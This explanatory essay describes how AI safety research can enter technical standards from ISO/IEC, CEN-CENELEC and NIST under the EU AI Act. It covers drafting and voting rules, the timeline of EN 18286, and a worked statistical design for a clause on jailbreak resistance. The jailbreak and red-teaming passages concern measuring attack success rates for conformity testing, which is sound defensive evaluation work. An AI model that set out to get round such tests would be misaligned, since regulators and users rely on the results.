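# Designing AI safety research to feed technical standards from NIST, ISO/IEC and CEN-CENELEC

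## What is a technical standard, and who writes those for AI?

A technical standard is a published document that sets out an agreed way of making, testing, describing or managing something. Engineers have used standards for more than a century to fix the size of screws, the strength of steel and the wiring of plugs. Since 2017 committees have also written them for artificial intelligence. These cover what to call the parts of an AI system, how a company should manage the system's risks, and how to assess the robustness of a neural network (its ability to keep working when its inputs change). Three organisations matter most here. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42) writes international AI standards. CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 (JTC 21) writes European ones, many of them in support of the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on AI. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, is a government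 agency that publishes its own guidance and contributes to standards that others write.

### What makes a document a standard

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) define a standard as a "document, established by consensus and approved by a recognized body", that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use (*standard*, 2013, in Electropedia, the IEC's online vocabulary). A company's internal test manual does not meet this definition because no recognised body approved it, and neither does a benchmark that every AI laboratory reports. People often call such things "de facto standards", and they can be very influential, but nobody outside their makers had to agree to them.

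A note to the same definition adds that standards should rest on the consolidated results of science, technology and experience. The word "consolidated" matters for researchers because a single recent result, however striking, does not qualify.

"Consensus" also has a technical meaning, which is weaker than the everyday one because it doesn't require unanimity. Electropedia's *consensus* (2013) defines it as general agreement, with no sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned, and a process that tries to take everyone's views into account and reconcile conflicts.

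In the international committees, the chair decides whether opposition is "sustained" and whether the objectors are an "important part" of the affected interests, in consultation with the committee manager and, if necessary, the project leader. Under the procedural rules (ISO/IEC, 2026), an objector first states an objection at a minuted meeting and maintains it. The leadership then assesses whether an important part of the affected interests shares it. If not, the leadership records the objection and work on the draft continues. If so, the leadership must try in good faith to resolve it, but work can continue if that fails, because sustained opposition is not a veto. The objector can appeal.

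So a lone expert, even one who is right, is entitled to little more than a hearing, and a large company cannot formally block a clause it dislikes either. Under the rules, the leadership decides case by case which interests count as "concerned", which gives it considerable discretion. Consensus in this sense governs the drafting, but when countries later vote on a finished draft, the leadership counts the votes.

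### Normative and informative text

A standard contains normative text, which a company must follow to claim conformity, and informative text, which only explains. *Å skrive en standard* (2020), a set of course slides from Norway's standards body, Standard Norge, usually counts the numbered clauses, the normative annexes and the other standards listed as normative references as requirements. It treats the foreword, notes, examples, informative annexes and bibliography as guidance. Citing a research paper in the bibliography therefore doesn't require anyone to follow it.

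Under the drafting rules of ISO/IEC (2021), "shall" in the normative text marks a requirement, which a company has to meet if it claims conformity. "Should" marks a recommendation, which the company can decline, and "may" gives permission. Drafters use "must" only for constraints from outside the document, such as laws of nature or national laws.

In a hypothetical standard for image-recognition systems, "The provider shall test the system on each of the image distortions listed in Annex A and record the error rate for each" is a requirement. "The provider should also test the system on deliberately misleading images" is a recommendation, so a company that skips the test still conforms. "NOTE: Small changes that people cannot see can make a classifier fail" is informative. All three sentences might come from the same research paper, but they would affect what companies do very differently.

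ISO/IEC allow a standard to include a requirement (a "shall") only if it can be verified objectively, so they rule out phrases such as "sufficiently strong" as subjective. A requirement that an AI system be "sufficiently aligned" or "sufficiently trustworthy" would have the same problem. Drafters also may not specify a product's reliability or lifetime if no known test could confirm it in a reasonably short time.

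A method that appears in an ISO or IEC document is not necessarily part of a full standard, because the two organisations also publish technical specifications and technical reports. They publish a technical specification when, for instance, the subject is still developing or a full standard lacks support. A technical specification can still contain requirements. A technical report cannot contain requirements or recommendations. It provides information, such as a survey of the state of the art.

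### SC 42, JTC 21 and NIST

ISO and the IEC are made up of national members, such as BSI for the United Kingdom and the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) for the United States. They run a joint technical committee on information technology, JTC 1, and SC 42 is its subcommittee for AI. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), JTC 1 proposed SC 42 in 2017, and the subcommittee first met in April 2018. Its work ranges from terminology and data quality to testing, trustworthiness and the governance of AI in organisations. ISO lists ANSI as the secretariat, which does the administrative work, and Wael Diab as chair until the end of 2027.

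Only countries can vote in SC 42. Each gets one vote, according to slides by Diab, so the United States, home to many of the leading AI companies, counts for as much as any other voting member. A country can join as a participating member, which has a duty to vote, or as an observer, which may comment and attend meetings. Working groups of individual experts do most of the writing. The members appoint these experts, who act in a personal capacity and do not represent their governments or national bodies. Each country's mirror committee decides how it votes. Outside organisations can also take part as "liaisons". SC 42's liaisons include MLCommons, a consortium that produces AI benchmarks, as well as Consumers International and the Partnership on AI. Liaisons in the top category can propose new projects and appoint experts, but they cannot vote.

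JTC 21 looks much the same from a distance. CEN and CENELEC, the European committees for general and for electrotechnical standardisation, set it up in June 2021, and experts join it through their national standards bodies. What sets it apart is that much of its work has a client. In May 2023 the European Commission, the EU's executive, formally requested standards for the part of the AI Act that governs high-risk AI systems, meaning systems in sensitive uses such as medical devices or the screening of job applicants. The European Commission lists ten subjects in its request:

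- risk management
- governance and quality of datasets
- record keeping through logs
- transparency and information for users
- human oversight
- accuracy
- robustness
- cybersecurity
- quality management, including monitoring after a system is on the market
- conformity assessment, the procedure for checking that a system meets the requirements

CEN and CENELEC are independent of the EU institutions and can start other standards on their own initiative, so the request does not cover everything JTC 21 does.

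Accounts differ on how much the Commission steers the work it requests. The Commission says its officials attend plenary, working group and task group meetings as counsellors and observers, and take no part in drafting. Hennessy and Mügge, in *European standardization in flux* (2026), write that the EU has, by its own admission, actively joined working group discussions in exceptional ways, above all on fundamental rights. Some of their evidence comes from off-the-record conversations, so readers can't fully check it. The two accounts are compatible if speaking in a drafting meeting does not count as drafting, but that is a fine distinction. Their explanation of why the Commission would want to intervene is persuasive. Legislators delegate technical detail because they lack the expertise and because a committee can revise a standard more easily than a parliament can amend a law. Yet a standard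 that defines "discrimination" or "safety" also settles political questions, which are hard to delegate.

The international and European committees share material. Under the Vienna Agreement between ISO and CEN, European standards can refer to international ones or adopt them whole, and SC 42 has set up a group to cooperate with JTC 21 on this basis. The Commission prefers international standards where they fit the law, but they do not always fit. The best-known example is ISO/IEC 42001, SC 42's 2023 standard for managing AI within an organisation. The Commission judged that its goals and definitions did not match the quality management system that the AI Act requires, and requested a new European standard.

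NIST, by contrast, is part of the US Department of Commerce. Its main work is measurement, and it has no member countries and holds no international ballots. Its best-known AI document, the AI Risk Management Framework of 2023, is voluntary guidance that NIST wrote after public consultation. It is not a consensus standard by the definition above, though companies often use it like one. NIST has no vote in SC 42 because ANSI holds the American one. It influences standards through staff who serve as experts on committees and through measurement research that those committees can build on. It has also begun to prepare "zero drafts", preliminary texts that it develops with public input and then offers to a standards body.

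### How a voluntary document comes to bind

According to ISO/IEC, a standard does not by itself oblige anyone to follow it, but legislation or a contract that refers to it can. The *Standard Handbook for Electrical Engineers, Fourteenth Edition* reports that most early standards in the electrical industry were voluntary, and that some became compulsory when governments put them into regulations, agencies adopted them, or companies wrote them into specifications.

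The simplest way to make a standard binding is through a contract. A hospital buying diagnostic software can require it to conform to a named standard, and a supplier that falls short is then in breach. Public procurement works the same way on a larger scale. If a government department requires a standard in its tenders, every bidder has to meet it, including companies that no AI law covers.

Legislators can also make a standard compulsory by citing it in a statute. In EU product law, they instead set general requirements and leave the detail to harmonised standards, which the European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Pouget, Holtman and Emborg (2025) illustrate this with Article 9 of the AI Act, under which the provider of a high-risk system must reduce the remaining risk until it "is judged to be acceptable". The Act does not specify who makes that judgement or how. A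 standard could specify who sits on the team that judges the risk, when to consult the people affected, which techniques to use to estimate the risk and which known hazards to check.

After CEN and CENELEC publish such a standard, the Commission assesses it against the Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. A provider that follows the standard then has a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities and courts presume the provider meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The burden of proof is on any authority that thinks the system falls short.

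Providers don't have to follow the standard. Pouget and colleagues note that they can rely on their own reading of the law, helped by books or legal opinions, and that this may be quicker or suit their product better. But they then lose the presumption of conformity and have to show that they meet the requirements of the Act itself. Few compliance departments would choose that for long, so a voluntary standard can become the usual way to comply with the law.

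The presumption of conformity applies only to standards that the Commission has cited, so a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001 does not provide it. Each cited standard will have an annex that maps its clauses to provisions of the Act, and the presumption covers only those provisions. In May 2026 the Commission still expected the first of the requested standards that year and would then assess them, so no provider could yet rely on one. The currently requested standards leave out general-purpose AI models such as large language models, for which the Commission has endorsed a separate code of practice. If standards are late, Article 41 of the Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" in their place.

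Courts also give standards weight. In negligence cases, lawyers use them as evidence of what a careful company would have done, so following them helps a defendant but doesn't guarantee a win. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), an Irish builder had sued a supplier over crushed stone that damaged a building in Dublin. The EU's Court of Justice held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law, so the Court could rule on what the standard meant. It also held that the presumption attached to the standard did not settle whether the stone was good enough under Irish sales law, so a supplier whose product conforms may satisfy a regulator and still be liable to a customer.

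The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade gives international standards a special status, to stop countries from using their own standards to keep out imports. This is one reason the European committees try to build on the work of ISO and the IEC.

### Why safety researchers would want a standard

AI safety research studies how AI systems go wrong and how to prevent it. It includes evaluation, which tests what a system can do or tends to do; robustness, which examines whether a system still behaves well under unusual or hostile inputs; interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings; and alignment training, which tries to make a model pursue what its developers intend. Most of this work ends as a paper or code that a company can use or ignore. A standard can carry the same result to companies that never read the paper,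 give an assessor something to check and, in Europe, tie it to a legal duty. Standards committees also need the research. *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act* (Pouget and Zuhdi, 2024) compares AI with HIV tests, for which the European Commission's specifications set out how many experiments to run, who should administer the test, what to measure and what score is good enough. Nothing similar existed for AI. When the Commission's Joint Research Centre examined eight promising AI standards, it rated the maturity and detail of every one as middling or poor. Pouget and Zuhdi attribute much of the problem to the technology. Engineers can check ordinary software piece by piece against its specification, but they have to judge a machine-learning system mainly by testing it, and researchers are still developing rigorous ways to do that.

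## How does a draft become a standard, and how long does it take?

A research result that reaches a standards committee goes through several rounds of drafting, comment and voting before it becomes part of a standard that a company can claim to follow. ISO gives its projects 18 to 36 months for this. European standards that support a law take about six years on average, partly because the Commission has its own steps before and after drafting.

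### The route at ISO and the IEC

A project starts with a formal proposal, usually from a national standards body. Under the ISO/IEC procedural rules, the proposal needs approval from two-thirds of the committee's participating members that vote. Four or five participating members, depending on the size of the committee, also have to commit experts to the work. A proposal on a narrow subject can therefore win the vote and still fail because too few countries have experts to send.

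Experts in a working group then write a working draft. Once they think it is ready, the committee circulates it as a committee draft to its national members, who have 8 to 16 weeks to comment. The committee's leadership judges whether the members have reached consensus and, if in doubt, may accept a two-thirds majority as enough. Contested drafts can go through this stage more than once.

The enquiry draft comes next. Every national member of ISO and the IEC, including those with no seat on the committee, has twelve weeks to vote on it. The draft passes if two-thirds of the votes from the committee's participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Abstentions and "no" votes without technical reasons don't count.

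The quarter rule is often harder to meet. If only participating members vote, with 23 in favor and 9 against, the draft has 72% support, which is above two-thirds, but it fails because 28% of the votes are against it.

After the enquiry, the committee works through the comments. If it changes the technical content, members vote again on a final draft, with the same thresholds and a shorter deadline. They can only accept or reject that text, and the committee holds any technical comments for the next revision. If members approved the enquiry draft and its technical content stays the same, the committee can skip this vote and publish.

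### The route at CEN and CENELEC

The European process follows a similar order. A working group writes the draft, the national standards bodies put it out to public enquiry, the committee revises it, and the members then hold a formal vote. CEN and CENELEC give larger countries more weight in this vote, and approval requires a qualified majority. The 34 member countries include the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Türkiye, which have a say in standards for an EU law even though they are outside the EU.

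Members must also give each approved European standard the status of a national standard, without changing it. ISO and the IEC do not require this of their members. A European vote therefore directly affects 34 countries, which gives national committees a reason to argue over wording.

### Lighter documents

Technical specifications, technical reports and similar documents need less agreement than a full standard, and committees review most of them sooner.

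| Document | Who has to agree | Speed | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| International standard | Two-thirds of participating members' votes, with no more than a quarter of all votes against | 18 to 36 months | At least every five years |
| Technical specification | Two-thirds of the participating members that vote | Faster, because the draft skips the enquiry among all national members | Within three years |
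| PAS (publicly available specification) | A simple majority of the participating members that vote | Faster again if the committee starts from a text that another organisation has written | After three years, with one extension |
| Technical report | A simple majority of the participating members that vote | Depends mostly on the drafting | No fixed period |
| CEN Workshop Agreement | The participants in the workshop, with no national vote | Often about a year | After three years, with one renewal |

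The short review periods suit a young field because a committee has to decide after a few years whether to promote, revise or withdraw a method. A CEN Workshop Agreement on red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), for example, could appear while a full standard was still in its first drafts. However, it would carry less legal weight, because following it would give a provider no presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

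### Where six years go

In March 2026 members of the European Parliament heard that a European standard takes eight years on average. CEN-CENELEC's *Building Faster, Smarter European Standards for the Single Market* (2026) disputes this and points to a Commission evaluation that put the average at 6.1 years, from the request to the citation in the Official Journal. The accompanying policy brief, CEN-CENELEC's *Unlocking Europe’s Prosperity*, splits the time into three parts, using data from 2024:

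- The Commission takes 1.7 years to prepare and adopt the request, and CEN and CENELEC cannot start drafting until it has finished.
- Drafting takes 3.1 years if the Europeans write the text themselves, and 4.4 years if they build on an ISO or IEC document.
- Submission and citation take another 1.2 years.

Harmonised standards oddly take longer when they borrow an international text than when they are written from scratch. For European standards with no legal role, the two routes take almost the same time, 2.7 and 2.6 years, so the extra time seems to come from making an international text fit an EU law. CEN-CENELEC blame the Commission's quality checks and other procedures for most of the delay in harmonised standards. They have an interest in saying so, but their figures do show that about half of the total time falls outside drafting. Safety researchers therefore don't get a short cut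 into European law by getting a method into an ISO/IEC standard first.

### EN 18286, from request to citation

EN 18286 is the first standard to complete this route for the AI Act. It covers the quality management system that Article 17 requires, which is the set of documented procedures a provider of high-risk AI uses to control design, testing, monitoring and incident reporting.

The Commission made its request on 22 May 2023, when the Act was still a proposal, and set a deadline of April 2025. That allowed 23 months for work that takes 37 months on average, and the Act's final text appeared only in July 2024. CEN and CENELEC reported "significant delays" in September 2024 and then missed the deadline. In June 2025 the Commission replaced the request with one that matched the final Act, the *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025). Article 1 set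 a new deadline of 31 August 2025, less than ten weeks away. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the committees missed that deadline too.

In slides for EU governments, *Standards in support of AI Act* (Council of the EU, 2025), JTC 21 attributes the delay to the technical difficulty of writing standards that are the first of their kind, the time that consensus takes, and the arrival of many experts who had never drafted a standard. The slides also give the second deadline as August 2026, a year later than the date in the Commission's decision.

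The enquiry draft is dated October 2025. CEN and CENELEC approved the standard in June 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), and the catalogue entry in iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) gives the date as 11 June. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, dates the adoption to 12 July, but the June date is more reliable because it comes from the organisations that made the decision. The standard had been published by 30 July, when CEN-CENELEC announced it in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026).

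The Commission then cited the standard in the Official Journal through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. According to Digital Policy Alert, the citation took effect on 14 October 2026, and Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports that the Commission announced it on 19 October. Providers who follow EN 18286 can now claim a presumption of conformity with the provisions it covers.

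EN 18286 took just under 41 months (3.4 years) to go from request to citation. It missed its deadline but was faster than the average harmonised standard written by Europeans, which takes about 4.3 years. Drafting took about three years, which is average. The time saved came from the Commission, which cited the text within three months of publication, when the usual wait is more than a year.

Other AI standards may not go as smoothly as EN 18286, whose drafters could draw on decades of quality management standards. Many definitions in its enquiry draft use standard ISO/IEC wording, and two annexes match its clauses to ISO 9001, the general quality management standard, and to ISO/IEC 42001. The risk management standard it refers to was still a working draft at that point. In October 2026 all the other standards in the Commission's request were still in development, including those on robustness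 and cybersecurity, for which the committees had much less existing material to draw on.

### The shortcut of October 2025

At their meeting on 14–16 October 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC, which oversee all their committees, adopted a package of two changes meant to make the AI Act standards available by the last quarter of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* calls the package exceptional and temporary.

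The boards asked JTC 21 to form a small group of already active experts to finish the six most delayed drafts. The wider working groups would then see each text "for information and final comments" before it went to public enquiry.

The other was the formal vote, which a standard skips if the enquiry result is positive. The standard then goes to publication, and JTC 21 deals with the enquiry comments in the next version. ISO and the IEC also defer comments that arrive with the final vote. The European decision moved that cut-off one stage earlier, to the enquiry, when most outsiders first see the text.

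Suppose a researcher finds during the enquiry that a draft accepts a test she knows to be unreliable. Normally, she would send a comment through her national standards body, and the committee would have to consider it. Any correction would then be in the text that went to the formal vote. Under the shortcut, the flawed test goes into the published standard. JTC 21 has promised to begin the next version immediately after publication, but if that version takes the average drafting time, a correction to a standard published in mid-2026 would arrive in the second half of 2029. By then, companies would have built their procedures around the flawed test, and assessors would have been checking for it.

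So she has to get involved earlier, while the working group is still writing. That may not help much with the six delayed drafts, since the small group writes them and the working groups only review them at the end. Her best remaining chance is to persuade a few national mirror committees that a flaw is serious enough to vote against the draft at enquiry, because the shortcut applies only if the result is positive.

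EN 18286 probably took this path. Its formal approval stage opened and closed on the same day, nearly six months before the due date in the iTeh catalogue, as one would expect if there was no vote. The text may still have been edited after the enquiry. The scope in the October draft covers the "improvement" of a quality management system, while the later catalogue summary omits that word and adds that the standard is mainly for providers of high-risk systems. These differences could also just be loose wording in the summary.

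There is a reasonable case for the shortcut. In October 2025 the high-risk duties were due to start the following August, and even an excellent standard is no use to a provider if it is published after the provider's first inspection. Comments are not lost either, because the committee reads them after publication. But this postpones the work of reconciling objections, on which consensus depends.

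### How late standards moved the law

The EU then changed the deadline for companies too, through the Digital Omnibus on AI (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). The regulation is dated 8 July 2026 and appeared in the Official Journal of the European Union on 24 July. According to its second recital, the late standards and slow preparation by national authorities made compliance more burdensome than expected.

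The Omnibus delayed the duties for sensitive uses such as hiring, education and law enforcement by 16 months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It delayed the duties for AI in products already covered by their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices and toys, by 12 months, to 2 August 2028. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that the Omnibus became applicable on 27 July, six days before the first set of duties would have begun.

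The postponement also has a lasting effect, because high-risk systems already in service on the new dates fall under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. More systems will therefore escape the duties than under the old timetable. Delays in writing the standard contributed to this, though the European committees did not intend it.

If JTC 21 delivers the remaining standards by the end of 2026, providers of systems for sensitive uses will have about a year to apply them. JTC 21 has little room for delay, since the Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027.

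### The proposal to cut six years to four

On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed a new Standardisation Regulation, which it expects to cut the average time from six years to four. It covers only the standards that the Commission requests, about 3,650 of the 27,000 in force according to ABC Color's *Bruselas quiere evitar que China domine el diseño de los estándares técnicos* (2026), but the AI Act standards are among them. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) describes the main changes:

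- clearer deadlines for requested standards, which Eunews' *Technical standards for businesses* (2026) describes as binding
- interim documents that companies could use to support a claim of conformity while the full standard is in preparation
- wider use of technical specifications from outside the European system, under set conditions
- a role for other standards organisations where a need is urgent or highly specialised
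- clearer rules on "common specifications", the Commission's own fallback texts

The interim documents could matter most for safety research. A method that is good enough for a technical specification, but not for a full standard, currently has no formal standing under the AI Act. If interim documents can support conformity, some of those methods could carry legal weight years earlier, though how much will depend on the conditions in the final text.

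Deadlines alone will probably not get the average down to four years. CEN and CENELEC missed two of them for the AI standards, and the first was unrealistic. CEN-CENELEC put the Commission's citation time at 0.7 years in 2026, down from 0.9. They also say they now offer standards for citation as soon as they publish them, which saves a further 0.3 years. That brings the total to about 5.5 years, and the remaining year and a half would have to come from preparing requests and drafting standards more quickly. The European Parliament and the Council still have to approve the proposal, so it will probably come too late to speed up the current set of AI standards.

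### Against the pace of AI

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimated in 2025 that the length of the software tasks AI agents can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need, had doubled about every seven months since 2019. If that rate held, the length would grow nearly 60-fold over the 41 months of EN 18286, about 115-fold over four years and about 1,250-fold over six years.

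These numbers are rough because they cover only software tasks and change a lot with small changes in the doubling time. METR's data already suggested a faster pace from 2024, so a doubling time of seven months is cautious. Even so, the Commission's reform would leave a gap of two orders of magnitude between the systems drafters have in mind when they start and the ones companies sell when the standard takes effect.

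Delay affects some clauses more than others. The duties in EN 18286 to plan tests, document them and report serious incidents apply however capable the system is. But a clause that required a particular test, with a pass mark chosen for the models of May 2023, would have been out of date well before the Commission cited the standard.

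## What must a research result look like before a committee can use it?

Drafters can turn a research result into a requirement only if someone who had no part in the research can check whether a product meets that requirement. For the AI Act standards, the Commission decides whether the drafters have succeeded, because it chooses which standards to cite in the Official Journal. ISO and the IEC have drafting rules with much the same purpose, and NIST sets its own condition before it starts on a topic.

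### The Commission's checklist

CEN-CENELEC and the European Commission agreed on a checklist for the outside consultants who can assess harmonised standards on the Commission's behalf. For the AI Act, the Commission uses the same checklist, but its own staff do the assessments, mainly in its AI Office, with support from the Joint Research Centre (JRC). The Commission described the main criteria in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The table lists these criteria beside invented clauses.

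| Criterion | A clause that would probably fail | A clause that comes closer |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements fit EU law, without interpreting it or repeating it unsuitably | "The system shall have an appropriate level of robustness" | "The error rate on the distorted images in Annex A shall be at most 2 percentage points above the rate on the originals" |
| Clear text leaves no room for arbitrary choices | "The provider shall test the system against relevant attacks" | "The provider shall test the system against every attack in Annex B" |
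| Reproducible, appropriate tests show compliance in an objectively verifiable way | "Experts shall try to break the system and report whether they are satisfied" | "The tester shall make 300 attempts by the procedure in Annex C and report how many succeed" |
| Requirements concern the product's design and properties, not the company's competence or resources | "The provider shall employ three experienced security testers" | "The system shall suspend an account after ten blocked requests in an hour" |

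It is hard for a standard to fit the law without interpreting it. A clause that repeats the Act gives an assessor nothing to check, but a limit of 2 percentage points implies a view on how much robustness is "appropriate", the Act's word. In its reply, the Commission does not explain where adding detail becomes interpretation.

The criterion about the company affects many proposals from safety research, such as an internal safety board or a minimum budget for red-teaming. These may be good ideas, but a company could have both and still sell an unsafe system. The criterion can't be absolute, though, because the Commission requested a quality management standard, which is mostly about a provider's procedures, to support Article 17 of the Act.

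The European Commission checks whether a standard follows the law and the standardisation request, but says it may not interfere with technical content beyond that. If a committee picked the weaker of two reproducible tests, the Commission could object only if that test failed to show compliance with the Act. Most of the scientific judgement therefore falls to the working group. After a standard is cited, an EU government or the European Parliament can still lodge a formal objection, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation.

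### What the February 2025 review found

In February 2025, about a dozen officials from the JRC and the European Commission's digital department reviewed all the draft AI Act standards against this checklist. The Commission said the main problems were the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. It gave no examples and did not say whether the drafts had too little detail or too much.

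*Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 policy brief from the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), warns that documents containing only guidance and recommendations cannot support a presumption of conformity. It also warns against an excessive number of requirements, especially abstract or open ones. A draft can have both faults if it contains dozens of "shall" clauses and an assessor could check none of them. The brief carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily reflect the Commission's official position, but JRC staff took part in the review a few months later.

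How much detail a standard can specify depends on the requirement. According to the JRC brief, a standard may be unable to fix accuracy metrics and thresholds for all high-risk AI, since a tumour detector and a CV screener fail in different ways. The standard can still require each provider to choose metrics and thresholds that are demonstrably appropriate, and it can state the criteria for choosing them and the evidence to keep. Logging is easier to specify, because every system can record a minimum set of data such as timestamps, software versions and user actions. For cybersecurity, where new attacks keep appearing, the brief proposes that standards set security objectives and specify how to verify them through testing.

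A result can enter a standard either as a fixed test for one type of system or as a rule for choosing and justifying tests across many types. Researchers tend to offer fixed tests, in the form of new benchmarks. For a standard that covers all high-risk systems, a method for telling whether a benchmark suits a given use may be more useful.

The standards need to fit together, so a robustness test has to measure failures that count as risks under the risk management standard. Even a good test creates work for the committee if it uses its own definition of harm.

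### The ISO and IEC drafting rules

Under Part 2 of the ISO/IEC Directives, requirements must be objectively verifiable, which rules out "sufficiently aligned", and drafters should express them in terms of performance rather than design wherever possible. "The system shall refuse at least 99% of the requests in Annex A" is a performance requirement. "The developer shall train the system with human feedback" is a design requirement, which would mandate one technique without specifying the result. So a paper that introduces a better training method seldom gives a committee a requirement, though the test that showed the method was better might.

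Under the neutrality principle, drafters must write a standard so that the maker, the buyer or an independent body can each assess conformity with it. A test that only one institute can run, because it alone has the data or access to the model's weights, is hard to reconcile with this principle. ISO also limits the assessment content of a product standard to what testers need for repeatable and reproducible results. A committee that wants to add more has to put it in a separate document, or in a separate part that users can apply independently.

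ISO/IEC's *Guidance for drafting normative documents suitable for use for conformity assessment* (2026) sorts the contents of such documents into three types and makes their separation its first principle. For a jailbreak standard (a jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse), they would look like this:

- requirements on the thing under assessment, such as a maximum rate of successful attacks
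- methods for a single assessment activity, such as how to choose the attacks, run them and score the answers
- rules for the assessment scheme as a whole, such as how often to retest and who issues the certificate

Most evaluation research belongs under methods. A committee can adopt a test method without agreeing on a limit, which is useful when researchers know how to measure something but no one yet knows how much of it is tolerable.

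### NIST's condition

NIST prepares zero drafts only on topics with what its *Outline* (2025) calls "a science-backed body of work". It doesn't specify how large that body must be, but the outline, for a zero draft on testing and evaluating AI, gives an idea of how NIST applies the condition. NIST judged the topic ready but not most of the methods, which it moved to an appendix because they are so varied and some lack maturity. The main text would define terms, explain how they relate and help organisations choose an approach. NIST considers the field to be moving too fast for anything more technical, and it asked reviewers to point out any content not ready for standardisation.

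NIST's working definition of a test is also narrower than ordinary usage. A test determines measurable characteristics through a strictly specified procedure that others can repeat. "Evaluation" is broader and includes qualitative judgement. Under these definitions, scoring a model on a fixed set of inputs is a test, while a week of free-form red-teaming is an evaluation.

NIST accepts that some objectives will never have tests, either because nobody can specify the relevant factors or hold them constant, or because the objective is too abstract to turn into criteria. Even where a test exists, its results will often be probabilistic and will go out of date as the system or its surroundings change.

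### Repeatability, reproducibility and validity

A measurement is *repeatable* if the same team gets close to the same result when it repeats the same procedure on the same item, with the same equipment and within a short time. It is *reproducible* if a different laboratory, with its own staff and equipment, gets close to that result. Metrologists measure both by sending identical items to several laboratories and comparing the spread of results within each laboratory with the spread between them. A committee needs reproducibility most, because the provider, the buyer and the authority may each commission their own test.

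Even repeatability is hard to achieve with large language models because they usually generate text with some randomness. Suppose a model's true jailbreak success rate is exactly 1%. If one team runs the same 300-attempt test many times, it will usually count between 0 and 6 successes, so its measured rate will vary between 0% and 2% even if the team makes no mistakes. Using more attempts per test narrows this range.

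Running a test more times does not remove differences in how laboratories run and score it. Suppose two laboratories score the same 300 answers, of which 3 give complete instructions for something dangerous and another 9 give part of them alongside a warning. A laboratory that counts only complete instructions reports 1%, and one that also counts partial help reports 4%. The laboratories could also differ in the instructions they give the model beforehand, the number of tries they allow per prompt, or the model version they access through the developer's interface. A standard has to state these choices, which a research paper can leave in a code repository.

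A test is *valid* if it measures what the clause is about. Some early jailbreak studies counted an attack as successful if the answer lacked stock refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry". A laboratory can reproduce that score exactly because the check is automatic. But the method counts harmless nonsense as a successful attack and misses answers that apologise before giving full harmful instructions.

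Validity also depends on where people use the system. English prompts may be a valid test of a customer-service assistant in Britain but a poor test of the same model in a Polish hospital. NIST similarly warns that a system that does well in one evaluation may do worse in deployment, where people interact with it differently. Researchers can help a committee by stating which uses their data cover, even if that makes the result look more limited.

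### Acceptance thresholds

An acceptance threshold is the pass mark. To set one, a committee needs a reason for the number and a rule for what to do when the measurement is uncertain.

The reason for a pass mark has to link the score to harm. If a service receives 100,000 jailbreak attempts a month, a success rate of 1% means about 1,000 successes. That might be acceptable if the worst result is a rude poem, but not if it is usable help with a weapon. The acceptable rate can't be determined from a benchmark alone or decided by its authors, because it depends on how much harm the people affected will accept. If there is no good reason for any particular number, the committee can require providers to run the test and report the result without setting a pass mark.

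ISO's engineering standard *Guidelines for the evaluation of conformity with specified requirements* (2022) covers how to compare a result with a limit when both measurement and sampling are uncertain. Its predecessor, ISO (2003), already counted all the variation in a result as uncertainty. For a jailbreak test, that would include differences between scorers as well as chance variation from sampling.

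### From "resists jailbreaks" to a clause

Suppose a company claims that "this model resists jailbreaks" and a committee wants to make that a requirement. The obvious first attempt is:

"The attack success rate shall be at most 1%."

A requirement that attacks succeed no more than 1% of the time leaves open which attacks to use, how many to try, what counts as success, and whether the limit applies to the measured rate or the true one. The last choice can decide whether a model passes. If 3 of 300 attempts succeed, the measured rate is exactly 1%, which meets the limit. But the exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 2.9%, so the true rate could plausibly be a fifth of the limit or nearly three times the limit.

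If the clause accepted any measured rate up to 1%, a model with a true rate of 2% would pass a 300-attempt test about 15% of the time. A provider that could run the test five times and submit the best result would pass with that model more than half the time, so the clause has to require that every run be counted.

A stricter clause would require the tester to show, with 95% confidence, that the true success rate is below 1%. The simplest test allows no successes. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of *n* failed attempts in a row would be 0.99 to the power *n*, which first drops below 5% at *n* = 299. About 300 attempts with no success are therefore enough.

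Providers will object that a good model could fail through bad luck, and they'd be right. With 299 attempts and no successes allowed, a model with a true rate of 0.1%, ten times better than the limit, would still fail about a quarter of the time. A bigger test fixes this because it can allow a few successes and give the same assurance:

| Successes allowed | Attempts needed | Chance that a model with a true rate of 0.1% passes | Chance that a model with a true rate of 0.5% passes |
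|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% | 32% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% | 39% |
| 3 | 773 | 99% | 46% |

In every row, a model at exactly 1% passes no more than 5% of the time, so the public gets the same protection. A provider that runs more attempts is less likely to fail by chance. A committee could reasonably let the provider choose the row, as long as the provider does so before testing starts.

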